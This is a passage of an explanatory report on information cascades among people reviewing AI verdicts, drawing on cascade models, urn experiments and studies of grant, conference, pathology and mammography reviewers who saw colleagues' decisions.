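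Without AI, the group would be right 84.5% of the time, which is better than every row of the table up to 71%. *Does Public Information Help Social Learning* (Zhang, 2023) proved that public evidence weaker than a private judgement always lowers the group's eventual accuracy, even if someone times its release carefully. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that public evidence slightly stronger than a private judgement can also lower accuracy, because everyone then acts on that one signal.

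The comparison for weak AIs depends on what reviewers do when their evidence is tied. As noted in the previous section, the 84.5% figure falls to about 75% if they toss a coin, and to 70% under the rule Lu and colleagues use. A 60%-accurate AI would then help. The 88.6% and 62.0% figures hold under all three rules, because an AI verdict below the threshold leaves no exact ties.

### When letting the AI lead is still better

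Reviewers act on how accurate they think the AI is, and they may be wrong. A group can therefore follow a poor AI from the first decision, or treat an excellent one as weak evidence. Treating a 90%-accurate AI as weak evidence gives a group accuracy of 86%, compared with 90% from following it. Following a 55%-accurate AI gives 55%, compared with 77% from treating it as weak evidence. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, too much trust in a weak AI also did more harm than too little trust in a strong one.

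If all mistakes are equally bad, letting the AI lead is better when its true accuracy is above *q*²/(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²), which is the accuracy of two private judgements that agree. For reviewers who are 70% accurate (*q* = 0.7), this is 84.5%. Reviewers start to follow an AI when it is as accurate as one of their own judgements, but the group benefits only when it is more accurate than two that agree, because a cascade without an AI starts when one answer is two judgements ahead. The gap can also matter for skilled reviewers. Those who are 90% accurate would start following the AI when it is 90% accurate, although letting it lead is better only above 98.8%.

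The required accuracy rises when missed AI errors are more harmful. If leaving an AI error in place is *κ* times as harmful as overturning a correct verdict, the AI's accuracy must exceed *κq*²/((1 − *q*)² + *κq*²). With reviewers who are 70% accurate, the threshold is 96.5% when *κ* is 5 and 98.2% when it is 10. An organisation that employs reviewers mainly to catch the AI's errors probably has a high *κ*.

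The timing of the AI's verdict also matters. Zhang finds that, with two possible verdicts and enough people deciding in turn, releasing public evidence later never makes the final verdict worse. Reviewers who see a 75%-accurate AI's verdict from the start end up right 75% of the time, compared with 89% if they see it only after they have settled on an answer. By then the record contains some private judgements, and an AI verdict that contradicts them makes the next reviewers go back to checking for themselves.

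This gain also depends on the rule for ties. Under the rule that Lu and colleagues use, a single revealed judgement can start a cascade, so a late prediction from a strong AI overrides it. In either version, the early reviewers work without the AI's help, and a queue of two or three people may end before the delay has any benefit.

### How a log of approvals misleads an outside observer

The reviewers in this model know when their colleagues' decisions are uninformative, but a manager or auditor who reads the log later may not. For example, if every reviewer is 70% accurate and confirms the AI's fraud label, the auditor might treat each confirmation as a separate check.

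| Confirmations in a row | Probability of fraud if each is a separate check | True probability, 60%-accurate AI | True probability, 85%-accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 78% | 85% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 78% | 85% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 78% | 85% |

With the 85%-accurate AI, the true probability stays the same because no reviewer adds any information. With the 60%-accurate AI, the first confirmation adds one private judgement and the rest add nothing. In both cases, the auditor's estimate rises with every approval. Lu and colleagues show that above the threshold, the auditor's log-odds exceed the correct ones by *N* × L(*q*) − L(*α*) after *N* approvals, so each further approval adds L(*q*) to the excess.

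This part of the model probably carries over best to professional review, because it doesn't require reviewers to follow the AI every time. If they rely substantially on the same AI verdict, their approvals provide less evidence than the same number of independent checks, and the log doesn't show how much less.

### How far the model fits professional reviewers

The exact percentages depend on assumptions that often don't hold for professionals. Lu and colleagues calibrated the model with an experiment in which news readers working on their own were right only about 51.5% of the time, so almost any useful AI was above their threshold. Trained analysts should have a higher threshold. Even the news readers followed the AI much less than the model predicts, as a later section describes.

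Fraudulent payments are also rarer than genuine ones. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and the AI classifies 95% of each kind correctly. Out of 10,000 payments, it flags 95 fraudulent ones and 495 genuine ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. If a reviewer who is 70% accurate privately suspects that a flagged payment is fraudulent, she should put the probability of fraud at 31%. If she just wants to be right, she dismisses the flag, and so does every other reviewer. They reject the AI's flags despite its high overall accuracy, and they do so without using their own judgement.

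A bank can avoid that outcome by telling reviewers to block any payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud. A first reviewer who suspects fraud then blocks the payment, while one who thinks it is genuine puts the chance of fraud at 8% and releases it, so the first decision again reveals a private judgement. Professional reviewers usually have such instructions, unlike the readers in the model.

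Many systems show a score rather than only a verdict. In an extension by Lu and colleagues, the threshold then applies to each item separately. If the scores are reliable and the starting odds are even, reviewers who are 70% accurate use their own judgement when the fraud score is 60%, so their review can be a real check. The same reviewers follow a score of 92%, which makes their review of that alert a formality.

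Adding a third possible verdict creates a different problem. Suppose reviewers must choose between "stolen account", "scam" and "genuine", and the first four choose stolen account, scam, stolen account and stolen account. If an AI that is as accurate as one reviewer then predicts "genuine", the next reviewer in Zhang's three-option model will not choose "genuine" even if she privately agrees, because her colleagues' choices have already ruled it out.

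The model predicts better results when reviewers differ in skill. If the AI is 85% accurate and most reviewers are 70% accurate, a specialist who is 95% accurate will trust herself over the AI. When she overrules it, the odds are more than three to one that she is right, so colleagues who know how good she is should follow her. The group then becomes as accurate as she is. Even when nobody knows who the specialists are, a dissenter probably has strong evidence, as the previous section explained. *Essays in Social Learning* (Zhang, 2015) shows that a choice of A followed by one of B can therefore be stronger evidence for B than two choices of B.

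Professionals are also not limited to evidence of fixed strength. The AI's verdict shifts reviewers' beliefs by only a finite amount, so Smith and Sørensen's result for unbounded signals, where private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, still applies. If reviewers can phone customers and sometimes obtain decisive evidence, someone in a long enough queue would eventually overturn a wrong AI verdict, but a short queue may end before that happens.

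The model is too optimistic because it assumes that errors are independent. A forged invoice that deceives the AI may well deceive people too. If reviewers believe they are 70% accurate but are right only half the time on payments the AI gets wrong, a group below the threshold corrects 33% of the AI's errors instead of 62%. In the news data, agreement with the AI varied much more between stories than independent errors would explain.

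An AI trained on reviewers' past verdicts is even less of a separate source. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models a related arrangement, in which an AI combines people's current beliefs into one signal and they then revise their beliefs in response. The paper examines whether they end up closer to or further from the conclusion they would reach by pooling all their private information. In the model by Lu and colleagues, by contrast, the AI's verdict comes from outside the group and never changes.

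The model also assumes that everyone judges the same item, so it doesn't directly cover a message such as "9 of the last 10 similar alerts confirmed". But that message could affect how accurate reviewers think the AI is. If they read it as a 90% success rate for the AI's flags, anyone who is less than 90% accurate should follow the next flag. Those confirmations then raise the displayed rate further, as in the previous section's example of copied alerts.

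Finally, professionals can talk to one another, whereas the readers in the model can communicate only by posting a verdict. Suppose eleven reviewers who are each 70% accurate write down their private judgements and combine them with the verdict of an 85%-accurate AI, weighting each according to its accuracy. They would overrule the AI whenever at least seven of them disagreed with it. This would keep 98% of the AI's right verdicts and correct 79% of its wrong ones. If the reviewers decided in turn, they would keep all of its right verdicts but correct none of its wrong ones. Sharing private judgements as well as decisions therefore makes the trade-off between keeping right verdicts and correcting wrong ones much less severe. Giving reviewers verdicts from different AI models also reduces it.

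## Laboratory experiments on sequential decisions

We can't tell from a review log whether a reviewer copied a peer or agreed with them, because nobody else knows the reviewer's private judgement. In laboratory experiments, economists solve this problem by having each participant draw a coloured ball, which stands in for the private judgement. The economists know which ball each participant drew, so they can see when someone's guess goes against their own evidence.

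### The urn experiment

Anderson and Holt published the first experiment of this kind in 1997, in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. One urn held two light balls and one dark one, and the other held two dark balls and one light one. A die roll decided which urn to use, but the six students weren't told the result. They took turns in random order, and each privately drew a ball, put it back and guessed which urn was in use. The others learned the guess but not the colour of the ball. A correct guess earned $2 and a wrong one earned nothing.

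A ball indicates the correct urn two times in three, which makes it nearly as reliable as the 70%-accurate reviewers in the theory sections. A cascade should again start once one urn leads by two guesses.

Cascades formed, but not everyone joined them. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues reanalysed 45 of the six-person sequences. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of them, and in another 27% someone broke one. More than a quarter of the students whose ball contradicted a cascade went against it, as did nearly 5% of those whose ball agreed with it, apparently by mistake. In theory, with balls of this accuracy, one cascade in five should settle on the wrong urn. The experiment produced some of these, which Anderson and Holt called reverse cascades.

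### What happens in longer sequences

Six decisions are too few to show whether a cascade lasts. Ten years after Anderson and Holt, Goeree and colleagues published results from sequences of 20 and 40 students, who earned $1 for a correct guess and 10 cents for a wrong one. They varied how reliably a ball indicated the correct answer. They counted a cascade as starting when one answer led by two choices, and as unbroken if everyone afterward chose that answer.

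| Accuracy of one ball | Students in the sequence | Sequences | Sequences with an unbroken cascade | Average number of cascades per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 56% | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 67% | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 67% | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 |

The basic theory predicts one cascade per sequence, which lasts forever. All 322 sequences had at least one cascade, but only 25 had one that nobody broke. Usually, a cascade formed, collapsed after a few decisions and formed again.

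Later participants could learn about the urn from these collapses, because in 84% of cases the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. Wrong cascades were also shorter. With 67%-accurate balls and 40 students, they lasted 5.5 decisions on average, compared with 8.3 for right ones.

Goeree and colleagues call this process self-correction, but it is slow. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right only about 21% of the time, and otherwise the group returned to the same wrong answer. Over a long sequence, the process still favoured the right answer, because when a right cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time. But a group needs at least six decisions to form a cascade, abandon it and form the opposite one, and few AI outputs get six reviews.

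More reliable evidence also made cascades much more durable. In an extra session with 20 students and balls that were 75% accurate, 28 of the 30 sequences had an unbroken cascade. When balls are more accurate, fewer people draw one that contradicts the earlier choices, and those who do have better reason to trust those choices. If trained reviewers are right more than three-quarters of the time, their cascades may be less fragile than the table suggests, although this result comes from a single session.

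To explain the frequent breaks, Goeree and colleagues fitted a model in which people make random errors and may also give their own ball too much weight. In the best fit, participants treated their own ball as if it were about two and a half balls. At that weight, two earlier guesses do not outweigh a person's own evidence, so later guesses still reveal private evidence, as with the overconfident reviewers in the theory section. The share of correct guesses kept rising along the sequence, whereas in the basic theory it soon levels off.

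### Do people follow others when it pays?

A single experiment includes few examples of any particular situation, such as guessing fourth when two earlier guesses contradict your ball and one matches it. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) therefore pooled the data from 13 experiments.

Weizsäcker's method doesn't require any assumption about how participants reason. For example, some participants were third in line, saw two guesses for urn A and drew a ball that pointed to urn B. The data show how often the urn was really A in those cases. If it was A 65% of the time, a person in that position would win 65% of the time by going against her own ball. Weizsäcker estimated this figure for each situation and compared it with the share of participants who went against their ball. If people judged the odds correctly, they would start going against their own ball once doing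 so won more than 50% of the time.

Participants switched much later: on average, they went against their own ball only when the odds that it was wrong were more than two to one. When following others would have earned them more money, most participants didn't do it, and they gave up a substantial part of their possible earnings.

Weizsäcker's web appendix repeats the analysis using only situations that came up more than 100 times, where chance should distort the estimates less. The line fitted to those data gives a switching point of about 66%, which is still roughly two to one. The appendix also shows that people were more willing to follow others after a unanimous run. Early participants mostly followed their own ball, but later ones learned fairly quickly from predecessors who had all agreed.

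In a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued that his method exaggerates the bias. Participants knew the contents of the urns and the chance of each urn being chosen, but Weizsäcker estimated these figures from the draws that happened to occur. In four of the experimental conditions, his estimates implied that even the first person in line could do better by betting against her own ball, which is impossible. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also applied his method to simulated players who had no bias, and the results showed a bias anyway.

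They then repeated the analysis with the true figures, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. About 95% of their data overlapped with Weizsäcker's.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of own ball being wrong at which half of participants go against it | 68% | 61% |
| The same, as odds | 2.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Participants who follow others when it pays | 44% | 60% |

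The bias remains in the corrected figures, but it is smaller and reduces earnings less. Participants earned 87% of the possible amount where they should have followed others and 93% where they should have followed their own ball. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also cite their own experiment with almost 20,000 observations, in which the bias nearly disappeared. The size of the bias is uncertain, but none of these analyses shows that people generally follow others too readily.

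Both estimates have the same implication for the bank. If a second reviewer disagrees with an equally accurate first reviewer, the odds that the first is right are even, well below both switching points. She should keep her own view, as 85% of people with tied evidence did in the experiments by Goeree and colleagues. If a third reviewer disagrees with two colleagues and everyone is 70% accurate, the odds are 2.3 to one that the colleagues are right. That is above both switching points, so she will probably follow them. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect copying in two-person review if reviewers care only about being right.

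### Discounting other people's evidence

Someone who ignores earlier guesses may doubt that the people who made them were thinking clearly. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, removed that reason for doubt by sharing the evidence itself. Participants estimated how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. They drew some balls themselves and learned what a partner had drawn from the same urn. Each draw was equally informative whoever made it, so each deserved equal weight.

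Among 500 people in Chennai, India, participants changed their estimates 54% less in response to a partner's draws than to their own when the two could talk. Poor communication did not cause this gap, because it was 87% when the experimenter reported the partner's draws exactly. In a second experiment, the gap was still 41% when participants sat beside their partner and watched the balls being drawn. The gap was only 17% among 4,489 online participants in Britain and the United States, most of whom believed they had treated both sets of draws the same.

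The effort of finding the evidence seems to account for part of the bias. Online participants normally clicked a button to draw their own balls. When their draws appeared on the screen without a click, the gap shrank to 4%, which Conlon and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. A bank reviewer who phones the customer may therefore hold her own view more firmly than one who only reads the fields on a screen. If so, active investigation would be useful for that reason as well as for the better evidence it produces, but these experiments did not involve any review work.

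*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) cites work by De Filippis and colleagues (2022) in which people overweighted their own evidence only when it conflicted with what others had done. People may therefore hold on to their own evidence most when it is most useful for catching errors.

### Failing to notice that others were copying

The theory section described a different mistake, treating copied opinions as independent. Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues tested for it in *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*. Participants took turns stating what they believed a good was worth, after seeing a private clue and all the earlier statements. Their answers matched a model in which people are overconfident about their own information, not one in which they overlook repetition.

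However, Agranov and colleagues report that Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) found a setting in which people overlook the repeated evidence in their predecessors' decisions. Four participants decided at the same time, then four more decided after seeing the first four decisions, and so on. Each person in the second group has already used the first group's evidence, so anyone in the third group who adds up all eight opinions counts that evidence five times, once directly and four times through the second group. To correct for this, they would have to subtract some of the first group's influence. Participants rarely did anything like that, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring their predecessors completely.

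The difference between the two results may come from how easy it is to see who influenced whom. When people decide one at a time, they can protect themselves by relying on their own evidence, even if for the wrong reason. When decisions arrive in batches, each batch repeats the earlier evidence many times, and a moderate bias towards one's own view can't compensate. Many review teams work like the batched groups, with several analysts handling alerts at once while looking at the same record of past decisions.

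Copied opinions can also be useful. Agranov and colleagues had students play 20-round games in groups of eight. Each student got a new ball every round, and each ball was only 60% accurate. In one version, everyone could see all the balls the group had drawn. In another, they could also see one another's past guesses. Those guesses added no evidence, so a perfect reasoner would ignore them.

Students who saw other people's guesses were right about 5% more often on average and agreed with one another more. When the numbers of red and green balls were close, they chose the better-supported colour 79% of the time, compared with 73% for students who saw only the balls. When the balls clearly favoured one colour, the guesses had hardly any effect. The students seem to have used the guesses to check their own counting. Most of the comparison was between different sessions, some online and some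 in a laboratory, but students who saw guesses behaved much the same in both settings.

Peer history might likewise help reviewers who have all the evidence but struggle to weigh it. In this experiment, though, the others made counting errors that differed from person to person, and colleagues are a much weaker check when everyone finds the same item misleading.

When everyone could see all the balls, groups of eight did better than groups of four. Worryingly, the larger groups did no better when students saw only their own balls and the others' guesses, which is closer to most peer history, even though they had twice as much evidence between them. Agranov and colleagues also describe a study of pairs by Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020), in which letting partners see each other's guesses made no significant difference to accuracy.

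### Expertise and the order of decisions

Most of these experiments used students, who have no professional experience of judging how informative other people's decisions are. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, ran an urn experiment with professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange where traders constantly watch each other. The professionals were better than a student control group at judging how much information earlier choices contained. Unlike the students, they also made the same decisions whether payoffs were presented as gains or losses.

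This suggests that experience can make people more selective about whom they follow. But futures traders get unusually good practice, because they soon learn from prices whether following the crowd was a mistake. Fraud analysts often lack such feedback. The traders were also judging urns, so the experiment tested their skill at reading other people's behaviour rather than their knowledge of markets.

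In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2021) ran a laboratory experiment comparing majority verdicts from people who judged independently with those from people who could see earlier participants' answers. Majorities were more often wrong when earlier answers were visible, because early mistakes influenced the people who came later. Cascade theory predicts this group loss, and a modest pull towards the first answers is enough to produce it, even if nobody completely ignores their own opinion.

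If early decisions have so much influence, reviewers might do better with a full list of decisions in order than with a total, because the list shows when someone broke a long run of identical decisions. *Determining social mechanisms for sequential decision-making in a virtual pedestrian route choice* (2025) suggests that people make little use of the order. Participants saw eleven people choose between routes in a simulated evacuation and then chose one themselves. They mostly responded to the overall majority, and the order of the choices mattered little. Some took the less popular route to avoid a crowd, a motive that reviewers don't have. Still, adding times and names to a peer history may not be enough to make reviewers think about who was copying whom.

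### From urns to review queues

In the urn experiments, researchers know what evidence each person had and how strong it was, so they can identify copying and calculate whether it was a good idea. This is almost never possible with real reviews. The experiments gain this control by leaving out several features of review work, and most of these omissions probably make copying look rarer than it is in practice.

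Workload is probably the most important difference between the laboratory and real review queues. A participant gets her ball immediately and without effort, while a reviewer may need ten minutes to reach a private judgement and have a hundred alerts waiting. People overweight evidence they worked to find, but this can't keep a reviewer from copying if she never examines the output. Real queues should therefore produce more copying than the laboratory, mainly among reviewers who skip the examination.

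Career concerns could also make reviewers more likely to copy their peers than laboratory participants are. Participants earn money for being right and lose nothing extra for being wrong alone, so the experiments leave out reputational herding, in which people copy others to protect their reputations. That motive could lead even the second reviewer to copy the first.

The effect of showing reviewers similar cases is harder to assess. Everyone in an urn experiment knows that the earlier guesses concern the same urn, whereas the alerts that peers handled may have little to do with the current one. Reviewers who notice the differences should copy less than the experiments' participants do. If they treat "similar" as "the same", they will copy about as much as the participants, but with worse results.

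An AI verdict probably increases copying, because every reviewer usually sees it, so it tends to match the first colleague's decision. As the previous section showed, a second reviewer who disagrees with an equally accurate colleague should defer if the AI agrees with him. If both reviewers are 70% accurate and the AI is 75% accurate, the odds that she is wrong are three to one, which is above even Weizsäcker's switching point. If the AI agreed with her instead, it would strengthen her resistance to copying him. This calculation assumes that she gives the AI's verdict full weight and that her colleague decided without it. If he simply accepted the AI's verdict, the odds are only about 1.3 to one, but she can't tell that from the screen.

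## Expert reviewers who saw colleagues' verdicts

Participants in urn experiments have no training in the task and only a few dollars at stake. Doctors, scientists and investors who check one another's work have years of training and usually care about the result. Their own judgements should be more reliable, which gives them less reason to follow colleagues, but their colleagues' judgements should be more reliable too. Several research teams have measured how much such experts change their judgements when they see colleagues' verdicts on the same item. None of these studies involved AI or tested verdicts on similar items.

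### Invented scores in a grant competition

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues describe an experiment they added to a 2017 competition for medical research proposals. The reviewers were faculty members at seven US medical schools. Each first gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8 without seeing anyone else's opinion. Then 247 of them saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", supposedly from other reviewers. The researchers had invented the range and set it entirely above or below the reviewer's own score, so that everyone else seemed to disagree.

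Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of these reviews. A control group saw only their own scores again and changed none of them in 30 reviews, so the displayed scores caused the changes, rather than the chance to revise. All but one of the changes were towards the displayed scores, and 87% were by one point. Including reviewers who kept their scores, the average shift was about half a point.

Only the competition's staff could find out who had changed a score, so reputational herding was unlikely. The reviewers probably changed their scores because they took their colleagues' scores as evidence. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that, under a standard statistical model, they should have done so more often, since a reviewer should adjust at least a little when several competent colleagues disagree with her. Like the urn participants, the experts gave other people's evidence too little weight.

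Small changes can still alter a decision when only the top few proposals win. The organisers based the awards on the original scores. If they had used the revised scores, only two of the six winning proposals would still have won. The displayed scores were invented, so this turnover was noise. Real colleagues' scores would contain some information, but the experiment had no independent measure of a proposal's quality, so it can't show whether seeing them would make experts more accurate.

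Reviewers who had given very low scores were the least likely to change them, raising them 24% of the time. Those who had given very high scores lowered them 64% of the time, and those who had given middling scores changed them about half the time in either direction. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that reviewers may see either excessive leniency or excessive strictness as the worse mistake, and try to avoid it.

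The reviewers readily lowered scores that looked too generous but seldom raised scores that looked too harsh, so they seem to have been most worried about being lenient. If reviewers of AI outputs behave the same way, seeing peers' decisions will lead them to withdraw an approval more easily than an objection.

Women also changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men with similar careers, mainly where most of a proposal's other reviewers were men. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs 24 percentage points less often than the rest. Review quality explained little of either difference, because men's and women's scores were about equally close to the consensus, and highly cited reviewers' scores were no closer to it than others'. When people can see one another's verdicts, those who keep their original verdicts gain influence over the result, whether or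 not they are better judges.

### Discussions at a machine-learning conference

A randomised trial at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested whether the person who opens the referees' discussion of a paper has too much influence on the outcome, and found no such herding (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020, *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*). Three or four referees usually score each ICML submission independently, from 1 to 6. They then read one another's reviews and the authors' reply, and discuss the paper online.

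The researchers chose 1,544 borderline papers on which the referees disagreed. For 755 of them, they asked the most favourable referee to open the discussion and the least favourable one to join later. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Not everyone complied, but the referees who opened discussions had given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If referees had followed the opening speaker, the first group would have had the higher acceptance rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points lower for the first group to 1 point higher, so a large effect in the expected direction is unlikely.

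The referees did influence one another. In both groups, the spread of scores on a paper shrank by about a fifth, while the average score hardly changed. Referees who opened a discussion moved towards their colleagues' opinions, so the group converged near the middle of its original opinions instead of on the first speaker's.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues summarize the trial in *Effect of Positive vs Negative Reviewer-Led Discussion on Herding and Acceptance Rates* and conclude that peer review needs no specific measures against herding. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because every referee in the trial could read the other reviews, so there was no comparison with referees who couldn't. The trial tested the order of speaking, and its result is compatible with a strong effect of seeing others' verdicts.

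The referees were also better protected than someone looking at a display of earlier decisions. They had each written a full review and seen everyone else's before the discussion began, so they learned little from the opening message. Messages also contain reasons. If a colleague writes that a proof fails at a certain step, a referee can check that step. If she sees only a score of 2, she can only decide how far to trust the person who gave it. At the bank, a note that the customer's builder had confirmed the invoice by phone would be much easier to assess than "9 of the last 10 similar alerts confirmed".

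Discussion doesn't necessarily improve a verdict, even when reviewers share their reasons. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of hospital care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them. If it had brought reviewers closer to the truth, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

Who speaks first may matter more in ordinary workplaces, where people volunteer to do so. In a 1992 experiment by Weisband, first speakers who volunteered influenced their groups much more than those chosen at random, although the groups knew when the choice was random and may have discounted those speakers' views.

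### Pathologists who saw an earlier diagnosis

Second opinions in pathology are closer to the review of AI outputs, because the second doctor often receives the first doctor's verdict and examines the same evidence. They were also easier to score in the two studies described here, because a panel of three specialists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for each sample, and the researchers treated that diagnosis as correct.

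Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, ran a randomised trial with 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease under the microscope. Each examined 18 samples, which could be anything from a harmless mole to an invasive melanoma, and examined them again at least a year later. The second time, they also saw another specialist's real diagnosis for a random selection of the samples. The researchers always picked a diagnosis that was either more severe or less severe than the participant's own first one.

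Doctors sometimes change their minds on a second look, so the trial compared samples shown with an earlier diagnosis to samples shown without one. Seeing a more severe diagnosis made doctors 52% more likely to raise their own, and seeing a milder one made them 38% more likely to lower it.

Colleagues' diagnoses also swayed doctors who had been right the first time. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, seeing a more severe diagnosis almost doubled the chance that these doctors would change a correct diagnosis to a more severe one. This shows that experts can abandon a right answer for a wrong one, but not how often they do so at work. The earlier diagnosis in the study always differed from the participant's own, so anyone who had been right was certain to see a wrong one. In practice, the first doctor's diagnosis is often correct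 and can keep a second doctor from making a mistake.

Before the trial, some participants said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. MDedge reports that seeing a more severe earlier diagnosis still made these participants 29% more likely to raise their own, compared with 64% for those who said they were "somewhat influenced". The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so an organisation can't learn much about copying by asking its reviewers whether they do it.

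The effect may be larger outside a trial. According to AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022), the researchers think so partly because some participants may have kept notes from their first reading and relied on those instead.

To test whether seeing earlier diagnoses makes the final result worse, researchers need to use the diagnoses doctors would normally see, without selecting the ones that disagree. Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological Diagnosis of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, did this with 100 skin samples and 225 dermatopathologists. They combined diagnoses in threes, taking the majority verdict or, if all three differed, the middle one. The three doctors worked independently in the blind version, while in the sighted version the second saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both earlier ones.

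| | Three blind reviews | Three sighted reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three doctors agree | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agree, among wrong final diagnoses | 19.0% | 29.9% |
| All three give different diagnoses | 9.4% | 4.6% |

Both versions were more accurate than a single doctor, who was right 65.3% of the time. Neither version was clearly more accurate than the other, but the doctors who saw their colleagues' verdicts agreed more often, including when they were wrong.

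The basic cascade model predicts this pattern. Suppose three reviewers are each 70% accurate and choose between two verdicts. If they decide in turn, the third abandons her own judgement only when the first two agree and so already form a majority. The final verdict is right 78% of the time whether or not the reviewers see earlier decisions, but seeing them raises the rate at which all three agree from 37% to 58%. The loss of accuracy described in the theory section appears only in longer sequences of reviewers.

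In a panel of three, copying mainly makes agreement less informative. Kerr and colleagues' figures imply that about 59 of every 1,000 blind panels would be unanimous and wrong, compared with 90 sighted ones. A hospital that re-examined only the cases its doctors disagreed on would therefore miss about 50% more errors under sighted review. The third doctors were also more confident when their diagnosis matched both earlier ones. The specialists had classed one sample as an advanced invasive melanoma, but 7 of 16 sighted panels settled on a diagnosis no worse than melanoma in situ, an early form that has not grown into the deeper skin. Two of those seven panels were unanimous.

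Different groups of doctors made the blind and sighted diagnoses, and Kerr and colleagues did not assign the doctors at random. But the groups had similar experience, and the difference in agreement is large enough that it probably reflects what the doctors saw.

### Double reading of mammograms in England

In breast screening, experts sometimes see colleagues' verdicts as part of their daily work. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides whether to recall her for tests, a step called arbitration. Cooper and colleagues analysed records of 1,119,191 women at 43 screening centres.

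As the first section reported, second readers at a woman's first screening agreed with 74.7% of recalls when they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% when they could not. When the first reader did not recall a woman, the second reader recalled her in 2.32% of cases when sighted and 2.33% when blind. If sighted readers would otherwise have decided as blind readers did, they copied about one in six of the recalls they would have disagreed with, and hardly any of the decisions not to recall that they would have disagreed with.

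Copying a mistaken recall can keep it from being corrected, because only a disagreement is certain to trigger arbitration. Suppose the first reader mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour. If the second reader hasn't seen that verdict and finds nothing wrong, the case goes to arbitrators, who can cancel the recall. If the second reader has seen the verdict and goes along with it, most centres will call the woman in for tests without a third opinion.

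Among all the women whom the first reader recalled, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time under blind reading and 33.0% under sighted reading. If copying explains the whole gap, it suppressed about 2,200 disagreements in the sighted group, or 3 for every 1,000 women screened. Fewer disagreements should lead to more false alarms, and the final results fit this. Under sighted reading, centres recalled 4.16% of women, and 20.6% of those recalled had cancer. Under blind reading, they recalled 3.96%, and 22.1% of those had cancer. Screening found cancer in almost the same share of all women, 0.86% with sighted reading and 0.88% with blind reading.

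However, these were mostly comparisons between centres. Of the 43 centres, 23 nearly always used sighted reading, 14 nearly always used blind reading, and 6 used a mixture. Centres that chose blind reading may have had more experienced readers or served different women. First readers also recalled fewer women where second readers worked blind, which is one sign of such differences. The gap was 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.45 among second readers. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may also behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision.

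The six mixed centres had a similar difference in final recall rates, so differences between centres are less likely to explain everything. But readers there could choose whether to work blind, so the comparison still wasn't randomised.

Differences between centres explain the lower recall rate better than they explain the apparent copying. If readers at blind centres were just more reluctant to recall women, the blind second readers should also have recalled fewer of the women whom the first reader had passed, but they didn't. If first readers at those centres recalled only the clearer cases, second readers should have agreed with them more often, but they agreed less often.

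### How the rule for disagreements changes the cost of copying

A Dutch screening programme instead recalled a woman if either reader wanted to, with no arbitration. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2015 study of this programme by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which found that sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening caught) was 83.1% with blind second readers and 75.5% with sighted ones. Blind reading also led to more recalls (3.3% of women, compared with 2.9%) and more false alarms.

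The number of cancers found per woman screened did not differ significantly. The higher sensitivity therefore depends heavily on the rate of cancers appearing between screenings, which was 1.5 per 1,000 women after blind reading and 2.1 after sighted reading.

The two countries' rules make different kinds of copying harmful:

| If the readers disagree | Second reader copies a recall | Second reader copies a decision not to recall |
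|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators decide (England) | A false alarm can escape arbitration | A cancer can escape arbitration |
| The programme recalls the woman (Dutch study) | No effect, because one recall is enough | Screening can miss a cancer that the second reader would have caught |

Copied recalls can't explain the results under the Dutch rule. Unless the women or the first readers differed between the groups, second readers who saw the first reader's verdict must have been less willing to recall women the first reader had cleared. English second readers did not show this reluctance. Perhaps this is because a Dutch reader's dissent was enough to send the woman for tests, while an English reader's dissent only led to another opinion. A reviewer may object more readily when the objection starts a discussion than when it stops an action, such as a payment.

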